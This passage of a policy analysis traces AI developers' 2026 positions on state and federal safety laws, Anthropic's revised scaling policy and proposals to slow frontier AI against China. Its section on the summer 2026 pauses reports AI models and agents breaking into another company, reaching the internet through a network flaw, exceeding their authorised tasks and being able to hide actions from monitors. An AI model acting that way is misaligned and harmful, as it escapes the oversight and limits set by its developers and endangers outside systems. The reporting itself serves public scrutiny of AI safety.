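By June 2026, OpenAI had moved away from the White House on this question. In a policy agenda published on 3 June, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It described all three as emphasising transparency, public reports on catastrophic risk, whistleblower protections and enforceable accountability. It said that similar state laws could reduce fragmentation and prepare the way for a federal law.

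Industry groups had opposed the RAISE Act in 2025. CCIA urged New York's governor to veto it, and Tech:NYC, a trade group that Meta co-founded, warned that it could restrict innovation and conflict with federal policy.

OpenAI still wanted federal preemption of state laws, but its terms had changed. In March 2025 it had proposed relief from state rules for companies that joined a voluntary partnership. It now wanted Congress to pass a comprehensive law requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, and only then to override state laws on the same risks. This largely answers the earlier complaint that OpenAI wanted to remove state rules without replacing them.

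In August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI acknowledged that safeguards slow research and asked a state to impose them anyway. Under the delay version of the race argument, which holds that slowing American developers helps China, granting that request would help China. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom against state rules that would burden American companies with inconsistent standards.

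Self-interest could explain the request. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that large companies can absorb compliance costs and early-stage teams often cannot. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that tougher rules could create a "moat" around established developers, because newer ones would struggle to pay for the staff and technology needed to comply, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. But SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so few start-ups would face the stricter rules unless California lowered that threshold.

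The incident also exposed a gap in the law. Most of SB 53's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in at another company would not meet those categories if nobody got hurt. OpenAI later proposed a duty to notify any organisation whose systems a model enters without permission during testing.

On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including SB 813, which requires a state agency to set criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out that the law does not itself oblige developers to hire one. The endorsement could not have helped SB 813 through the legislature, which had already passed it, and Newsom signed it the same day. OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 is better evidence of a change,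 because OpenAI was asking for duties that did not yet exist.

### Google's proposal for a federal regulator

Google wanted a new national body to enforce frameworks. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which Google published in June 2026, calls this body a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. The industry would pay for it, and a government department such as Commerce or Energy would oversee it. Google based the idea partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under the supervision of a federal agency.

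The FARO would work as follows:

1. A company that develops a frontier model becomes a member. The test could at first be 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in SB 53, until experts devise one based on what a model can do.
2. Each member publishes a framework with risk thresholds, matching safeguards, security practices and a plan for incidents.
3. Before releasing a substantially new model, the member attests to the FARO that it has followed its framework.
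4. Independent auditors check each year whether the member did so, and report confidentially to the FARO.
5. Once the FARO has adopted technical standards, auditors could also test models against those.

In its early years the FARO would have the same main limit as SB 53, because auditors would check only whether a company had followed its framework, not whether the framework was good enough. A company could also correct problems before the auditor finished the report, and the public would not see it. Industry representatives would share the board with independent directors. But if the FARO later set strict standards, companies could no longer pass an audit just by keeping modest promises.

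In March 2025, Google had asked for voluntary tests and guidelines without mentioning Google DeepMind's framework. It now presented that framework as a model for national rules and said it had supported state laws that require frameworks. It also wanted the FARO to verify safety practices before companies launch frontier models in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier warning against "regulatory checkpoints".

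Google still wanted the federal government to lead on national security. Its plan for frontier models did not name China and mentioned a "global race" once, where it said the board should balance safety against speed to market. The FARO would set rules for the American market, so it could in principle apply to a Chinese developer that sells there, but Google did not explain how the body would make a foreign company join. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a regulator of this kind in July.

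### OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules

OpenAI went further in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress for compulsory rules on testing, independent assessment, security and incident reports. The rules would apply to the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems and would depend on what those systems can do.

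Lehane objected that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", which he called a fragmented system of private governance. He wanted standards with democratic accountability to replace it. In March 2025 he had used fragmentation as an argument against state laws, and he was now using it against companies' self-imposed rules.

Lehane did not name China. He did appeal to American leadership, but drew the opposite conclusion from before. He argued that a technical lead would matter little if people and governments didn't trust AI enough to adopt it, so strong safeguards would help America lead. This argument is about adoption and doesn't show that safeguards cause no delay. Someone who thinks the race has a finish line could accept his argument about trust and still worry about losing a month.

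In March 2025, Axios (2025) described leading AI companies as moving from "begging for regulation" to seeking policies that would help them grow and beat China. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called OpenAI's new position a reversal and reported that critics close to the White House saw it as an attempt to protect the company's dominance. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it now backed, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

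The Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI a strong motive to appear responsible, but it cannot explain the whole change, because OpenAI had supported the three state framework laws in June, the month before.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a voluntary White House Accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord fell short of the standard Lehane had set twenty days earlier, though he had also said that OpenAI would work on voluntary standards while Congress deliberated.

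### The fight over a federal law

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law that would for three years override state rules on how developers build AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills.

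The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, is the bill that matters most for safety frameworks. It would require the largest developers to write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte said it would give developers clear rules and keep the United States the global leader in AI (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

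OpenAI backed the compulsory audits in September but did not endorse the whole bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company had never before supported a federal requirement for outside assessment.

On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

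A federal floor would test what developers want from preemption. It would solve the problem for a company concerned that careless rivals face no rules. For a company concerned about the cost of following different laws, it would help only where states decide not to go further. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, raised the second concern at a debate on 1 December, saying the aim should be a "harmonized national approach" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In reply to proposals for a temporary freeze on state laws, Fiefia said three years is "a lifetime in AI".

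CCIA itself counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, fewer than one in eight. The 781 bills that OpenAI had cited in March 2025 were therefore a poor guide to how many laws it would have to follow.

### Political spending

Companies and their leaders have also spent money on elections in which these laws were an issue. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money to Leading the Future, a political group that favours a single national AI policy and campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded the same group with company money. Meta funded its own groups to support candidates in state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

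Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped pay for a campaign against a politician who wrote a law of the kind OpenAI now endorses. His donations don't show that OpenAI itself opposed the RAISE Act, which the company says it supports. Anthropic's spending and lobbying are consistent with each other.

### Positions in March 2025 and since

The table gives each developer's position in March 2025 and the most recent one on record. There is much less evidence for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

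| Developer | Federal preemption | Binding framework duties | China as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2025: for companies in a voluntary federal partnership. Latest: once a comprehensive federal law covers the same risks | March 2025: none proposed. Latest: supports state framework laws and wants mandatory national rules | March 2025: central. Latest: not named in its September 2026 call for national rules |
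| Google | March 2025: yes, for frontier models. Latest: the federal government should lead | March 2025: voluntary guidelines. Latest: compulsory frameworks, with a federally overseen body to verify them | March 2025: named only on patents. Latest: one reference to a "global race" in its plan for frontier models |
| Anthropic | March 2025: no request. Latest: prefers a national standard, but opposes blocking state laws without one | March 2025: compulsory testing if evidence showed critical risks. Latest: supports SB 53 | Both times: a reason for chip controls |
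| Meta | March 2025: complained of fragmented state laws. Latest: no change reported | March 2025: none reported. Latest: refused to sign the EU code | March 2025: against export controls on open models. Latest: none reported |
| Microsoft | No request reported | March 2025: none reported. Latest: signed the EU code | March 2025: in a post on chip exports. Latest: none reported |
| Amazon | No request reported | March 2025: none reported. Latest: signed the EU code | None reported |
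| xAI | March 2025: no submission found. Latest: sued over Colorado's AI Act | March 2025: no submission found. Latest: signed the EU code's safety chapter | None reported |

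## Have developers applied the race argument to their own rules?

Anthropic came closest to applying the race argument to its own rules in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It argued that if one company stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. But Anthropic did not mention China, and its nearest rivals were American. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training for safety reasons. Amodei then proposed that the industry slow down, but by no more than America's lead over China.

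### Anthropic's original promise to pause

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy already contained the promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic later described this as a promise to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". But it had warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

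Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without a pause, and later called the costs reasonable. But in May it also made the standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the company had to protect model weights against, while the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic explained that the biological weapons risk came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them access to one. It did not cite competition as a reason.

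### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. For each dangerous capability, the company now lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The two lists are similar for models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects this to satisfy its recommendation to the industry.

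They differ much more for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic set this threshold at models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. It recommends that a developer with such a model make a strong argument that the model would not make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It recommends a similar argument about the developer's own employees and about the model acting by itself.

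Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that recommendation on its own. It plans to do ambitious research into security, keep full records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish reports that outsiders review. But it wrote that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". Many of its specific plans are in a separate roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments".

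Some promises to delay remain, but they now depend on competitors. The first three rows of the table concern "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic ties to the threshold for automating research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
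| Competitors have or will soon have such models, and strong evidence shows that all of them can make that argument | Delay until it at least matches their reduction of risk |
| Competitors have or will soon have such models, and at least one cannot make that argument, or Anthropic cannot tell | No promise to delay |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

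Suppose Anthropic needs four months to contain a risk and is three months ahead of a careless rival. The old policy would have required it to wait all four months, but version 3.0 requires it to wait only while it considers its lead significant. If it decides after two months that its remaining one-month lead isn't significant, it may continue without having contained the risk. Anthropic did not say how large a lead must be to count as significant.

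Under its competitor clause, OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been careless before weakening a safeguard. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors, by contrast, applies only if there is strong evidence that all of them have been careful. So if outsiders don't know how well a rival protects its models, OpenAI should leave its safeguards as they are, while Anthropic has no duty to delay.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

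Anthropic's main reason was what it called a collective action problem, in which the risk to the public depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused development to build safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

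In its announcement, Anthropic added three difficulties it had met in practice:

1. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
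2. The "anti-regulatory political climate" had kept the federal government from acting on safety. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments and other companies to act together.
3. One company might be unable to meet the strictest safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

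The third difficulty is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic could have met the strictest standards, but the old policy required a pause if it failed to meet one. Anthropic could have kept that requirement, but gave it up because of the argument about careless competitors, which has much the same structure as the delay version of the race argument. In both arguments, a responsible party that slows down loses influence to a less responsible one, so it should keep going even when its safety work isn't finished.

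The race argument may also have affected the policy indirectly. Anthropic complained that policymakers had come to prioritise "AI competitiveness and economic growth", which technology companies had encouraged them to do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". If such appeals helped to prevent federal safety rules, they also helped to make Anthropic unwilling to go on binding itself alone.

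### Were the competitors Chinese or American?

In version 3.0, Anthropic refers to "competitors" and "other relevant AI developers" without naming a country, and its announcement does not mention China. The conditions therefore cover both American and Chinese developers.

An American company would probably end Anthropic's lead before a Chinese one did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind the United States. OpenAI was much closer to Anthropic, so it could catch up and release Anthropic from its promise to delay long before DeepSeek did.

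Chinese developers could still affect Anthropic's obligation under the second row of the table. Anthropic must match its competitors' safety measures only if every competitor with highly capable models is careful, so one careless Chinese developer at that level would remove the obligation even if every American company had excellent safeguards.

Anthropic had elsewhere used competition with China to argue for restrictions on the country. Testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December, Chhabra (2025) said access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He also noted that Anthropic had barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever they were based. In its essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies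 must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic does not cite Chinese competition in either text as a reason to loosen its own safeguards.

### Criticism and later versions

Transformer titled its report on the new policy *The end of voluntary pauses*, and Semafor reported in its headline that Anthropic had eased its restrictions "to avoid slowing development". Under version 3.0, the promise to pause no longer applies when a careless rival is close behind. The promise matters most in that situation, because a company is then most tempted to skip its safety work.

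Anthropic argues that a pause would do little good if a rival would carry on anyway. It now promises less about preventing danger from its models, but in return it offers more openness about the risks. Every three to six months it publishes a report on those risks, which must explain any gap between its own safeguards and what it recommends to the industry. Outside experts must review these reports once its models are capable enough.

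Some readers took version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would pause only in the situations it had listed. The company responded in version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, by stating that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is fair because a company can always pause whether or not its policy says so, but the change did not restore any duty to pause.

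Version 3.4, dated 8 July, keeps the condition about a significant lead but adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Anthropic also made the threshold for automating research harder to cross, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while other sources of progress shrank by half, AI would advance no faster overall, and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. If the definition of "highly capable" moves with that threshold, Anthropic's promises to delay would also take effect later.

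### The pauses of summer 2026

Within months of the reports about the end of voluntary pauses, both companies paused some of their work.

OpenAI was the first to pause some training, after its models broke into Hugging Face. Axios reported that OpenAI had suspended some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

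The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI's August pause, but the company's framework probably mattered too. OpenAI announced the pause on the same day it warned that Astra might have reached the framework's Critical threshold, which calls for safeguards during development. The pause is therefore the best example of a developer losing time in circumstances its own framework covers.

Anthropic announced its pause on 31 August in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, stopped using some higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Amodei wrote the next month that Anthropic had had incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe. None of the promises in Anthropic's revised policy seems to have required the pause, since they depend on highly capable models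 and on what competitors are doing.

OpenAI stopped again in September. A research model had exploited a mistake in the company's network settings to reach part of the internet, and OpenAI responded by halting training and evaluation of its strongest models. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, a Russian report that draws on Reuters, adds that OpenAI was already under scrutiny. Shortly before the pause, it had emerged that its agents had gone beyond their tasks while collecting data from US government websites and had found developers' access keys on the Education Department's site. Outside pressure may therefore have played a part, but OpenAI gave the security failure as its reason.

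Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

| Decision | Reason reported | Role of the company's framework | China cited as a factor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Attack on Hugging Face | Astra might have reached the Critical threshold | None reported |
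| Anthropic's August pause | Better alignment and security | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model gained limited internet access | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authorised limits in tests | None reported | None reported |

Before restarting training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software OpenAI used, moved between its systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws, tightened its network security, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access during frontier training.

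The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. The pause's length implies that it began on 20 September, although NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the original breach to 2 September.

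OpenAI decided on its own when it was safe to continue, and it announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

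The two OpenAI pauses together lasted about 25 days. Sacks, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, has argued that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". By that standard, a 25-day delay matters. The American lead probably shrank by less than that, because OpenAI stopped only some of its work and Anthropic was about as advanced. Still, a company that fully accepted the delay version of the race argument should have looked for a way to keep training, and nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI used China as a reason to restart sooner.

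OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August. By early December this had apparently produced no new framework, only changes in practice such as the compulsory monitoring and the ban on internet access. Anthropic loosened its written commitment in February, before competition had forced it to choose, and then held back in August without being obliged to. OpenAI paused twice without changing its written commitment.

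### How Amodei answers the objection about China

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, eight days before OpenAI's second pause began. He wrote that he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development around that summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown that a large group of AI agents could pursue goals nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

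He did not propose to stop training. Developers would advance more slowly and use the time to study and fix their models, which are now capable enough to be worth studying for this purpose. He compared doing the same in 2023 to learning human psychology from bacteria. His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for others.
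2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The government would grant them a waiver from competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, which start with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and end with a full pause.

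According to Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, Amodei told CBS News that China's refusal to slow down would be the "toughest dilemma" for his plan. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his written answer, that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have". If American developers slowed down by more than that, Chinese projects would overtake them.

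He therefore wanted to make the budget bigger. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked the United States not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one.

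Amodei's position is the clearest case of a developer applying the race argument to its own restraint. He accepts that America has a lead worth keeping and that slowing down uses it up. He rejects only the premise that every month of lead is worth more than the safety that could be gained by giving it up. In his view, competition with China limits how long a slowdown can last but is not a reason to refuse one.

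Trump has the same concern but favors nearly the opposite policy. He rejected a slowdown and has been open to selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Amodei would accept a smaller lead in return for safety and would refuse to sell the chips.

### Is the lead long enough?

Amodei hoped slowing down might allow "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If China is six or seven months behind and doesn't slow down, a one-year delay, almost twice as long as the American lead, would erase it.

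The calculation is more favorable if China depends on American progress. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones so closely. Besides distillation, they benefit from published research, stolen secrets and efficiency improvements that American companies have already shown to work.

If China gains about six months by following American developers closely, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that longer testing before release would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to do AI research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

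This weakens the race argument most as a case against tests and safeguards before release, which are the steps that frameworks most often require. But holding back a finished model doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside a company, so it would not give Amodei the time he wants.

His two remedies also conflict. If the United States stopped distillation and the other ways of following closely, its lead might grow to 13 or 14 months. Chinese progress would then depend much less on American progress, so each month of American delay would shorten the lead by closer to a full month. The larger lead would allow a one-year slowdown with little to spare, but not a two-year one.

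Qian doubts that any lead would be enough for the United States to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how large the lead had to be, nobody had a clear answer. Tests had shown Chinese models behind American ones throughout the past year, yet people still described China as catching up or even winning. Without a stated number, she argues, the demand to "get ahead first" could become a permanent reason not to regulate the speed of AI. Amodei's goal of keeping the lead "as large as possible" doesn't specify a number either.

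The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a mathematical model of a two-country race in which the leader wants to pause but the trailing country sprints to overtake it. The sprint ends when the trailing country becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is cut. The New Indian Express also notes that Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing information on incidents with Beijing.

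Amodei's levels of agreement with China include a speed limit on AI's self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War treaties that capped nuclear missiles. Another weakness is that this limit would be hard to verify. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

China's state media gave little sign that Beijing would cooperate. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back China's AI and exclude China from global AI governance. Chip controls could allow time for a slowdown but also make an agreement with China harder to reach.

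Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If a small advantage wouldn't, Amodei's limit on pacing is too strict. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump and thinks any such slowdown goes too far.

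Karpf objects that Anthropic was winning the American race when Amodei proposed to slow it down, so limits on the rate of progress might protect its position. That gives Amodei a commercial interest in the plan, though he could still be right about China.

### What other developers endorsed

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all expressed support for the essay. Altman's only specific commitment was to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, which is Amodei's first step. He agreed in general terms that developers need to control the pace of frontier development, but no one reported that he accepted a particular limit on OpenAI's progress. Evaluators delay a company little unless they find a problem, so of Amodei's steps, the race argument is weakest against the one Altman promised to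 take.

Altman's language had still changed a great deal. In 2025 he told a Senate hearing that the United States needed sensible regulation that would not slow it down (Wang and Bequelin, *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*). Two months earlier, OpenAI had warned the White House that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. The lead was still only six or seven months in late 2026, so a more comfortable lead does not explain why he now supported slowing down. In September he said his concerns were loss of control over AI and the concentration of power in one person or company (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

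Anthropic's position changed less. In March 2025 it asked for chip controls and government testing. In 2026 Amodei asked for stricter versions of both and added a call for a deliberate slowdown.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. If each company delays a model when it finds a problem, the others can continue.

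That view fits the race argument better than Amodei's plan does, because a delay at Meta alone leaves the US lead over China intact. This is true whether or not Zuckerberg had China in mind. But Zuckerberg's approach works only if each company notices its own problems and chooses to stop. Wang, who had told Trump that America must win the AI war, was by then leading development of Meta's Muse models.

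## Why might a company keep its framework while lobbying against regulation?

No single explanation fits every developer. In 2025 OpenAI behaved much like a company that makes voluntary promises to avoid stricter laws, while Anthropic asked for laws and later helped fund campaigns for them. By 2026, American state laws and European rules required most large developers to have a framework, so keeping one is weak evidence of what a company wants.

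Nobody can tell a company's motives from its public documents, because a company that believed in its framework could write the same text as one that published it for show. The people who lobby may also have different goals from the people who judge safeguards. At OpenAI, for example, Lehane runs global affairs and a separate committee reviews the safeguards.

Outsiders can still work out how a company would probably behave under each explanation and compare that with what it did.

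| Why the company keeps its framework | If a law would make the framework binding | If the framework is about to cause a costly delay | If new laws become less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| It prefers flexible rules written by experts | Supports the law, as long as experts can update the details | Accepts the delay | Keeps the framework as it is |
| It wants to forestall a stricter law | Opposes the law, unless a stricter one is likely | Accepts the delay only if breaking the promise would revive calls for a law | Weakens the framework |
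| It can change the framework, so the promise costs little | Opposes the law to the extent that it makes changes harder | Changes the framework | Has no particular reason to act |
| Customers, staff, insurers or foreign law require one | Doesn't much mind, if the duties are the same | Does what those groups insist on | Keeps the framework |

### Do companies simply prefer flexible rules?

The companies themselves give a similar explanation. The Future of Life Institute summarised their positions on SB 1047 in 2024. Google argued that mandatory pre-release evaluations and state oversight could fragment regulation, and it wanted the state to follow federal efforts. Meta asked for more flexible rules. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive advanced research abroad. Anthropic also objected at first, but after winning changes that softened the bill, it told Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits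 likely outweigh its costs".

Anthropic says it also adopted its framework in the hope that governments and other companies would build on it. If so, the framework was partly a trial version of a law, and keeping it while asking for legislation is consistent. Google began using its own framework in the same way in 2026.

SB 53 let developers write their own frameworks, so it was a good test of whether a preference for flexibility explains their lobbying. Anthropic's endorsement of the bill fits this explanation. OpenAI's early opposition doesn't fit well, because duplicated paperwork is a weak reason to oppose such a flexible law. Google's later proposal for an industry-funded regulator fits better, since experts would write the standards and could update them.

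### Could a framework keep stricter laws away?

Economists have studied this possibility in other industries. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that restrain themselves to prevent political action. The mechanism works like this:

1. A firm chooses how much to restrain itself.
2. Its opponents, who are consumers in the model, see what it has done and decide whether to seek a law. Campaigning costs them time and money.
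3. If they campaign, they may win a stricter rule.

The firm does best by restraining itself just enough that its opponents would gain too little from a law to justify campaigning for one. In standard economic models, a company deters rivals from entering a market by making entry less profitable, whereas this firm deters its opponents from campaigning by making them better off without a law.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would require six months of testing before each release, and each month of testing is worth $10 million to the developer's opponents. A campaign for the law costs $20 million and is certain to succeed. If the developer does no testing, its opponents can spend $20 million to gain $60 million, so they campaign. If the developer volunteers four months of testing, the law would add only two months, worth $20 million. That is no more than the campaign costs, so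 the opponents don't campaign, and the developer avoids two months of delay.

If the campaign had only a 50% chance of success, two months of voluntary testing would be enough to deter it, because opponents would have only an even chance of winning the four extra months, worth $40 million, that the law would add. If the chance were one in three, the developer wouldn't need to test at all. A firm that behaves this way tests more when a law looks likely and cuts back when it becomes less likely.

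The opponents don't necessarily lose from this. In the first case they get four months of testing, worth $40 million to them, without spending anything. If they had campaigned against a developer that did no testing, they would have gained $60 million and spent $20 million, for the same net gain. They lose if the developer cuts its testing after the campaign has disbanded. A company can revise its safety framework whenever it likes, so its opponents have to keep watching and be ready to campaign again.

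There is evidence that firms and their opponents behave this way, though it comes from environmental policy. Maxwell and colleagues measured the threat of regulation by growth in the membership of conservation groups, and found that a greater threat led firms to release fewer toxic chemicals. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

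The Seoul commitments came fairly close to meeting that last condition, since most of the leading American developers signed them, but they didn't prevent legislation. California's legislature passed SB 1047 three months after the summit and SB 53 the following year. Legislators could even copy from the voluntary promises when they wrote SB 53.

OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom is the best evidence that companies keep their frameworks to forestall regulation. In it, OpenAI offered European and federal commitments as a substitute for California's rules. But neither OpenAI nor Google had mentioned its framework to the White House in March. If the companies kept their frameworks to show that laws were unnecessary, they missed an obvious chance to say so, though they may have seen no need because the White House was not threatening them with a law.

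The explanation fits Anthropic badly, because a company trying to avoid regulation would hardly pay to help elect candidates who favour AI safeguards. But when federal regulation looked unlikely, Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, as the model predicts. The timing also fits Anthropic's own account, which is that it had given up hope of others soon accepting the same limits.

### How much does a promise cost if the company can change it?

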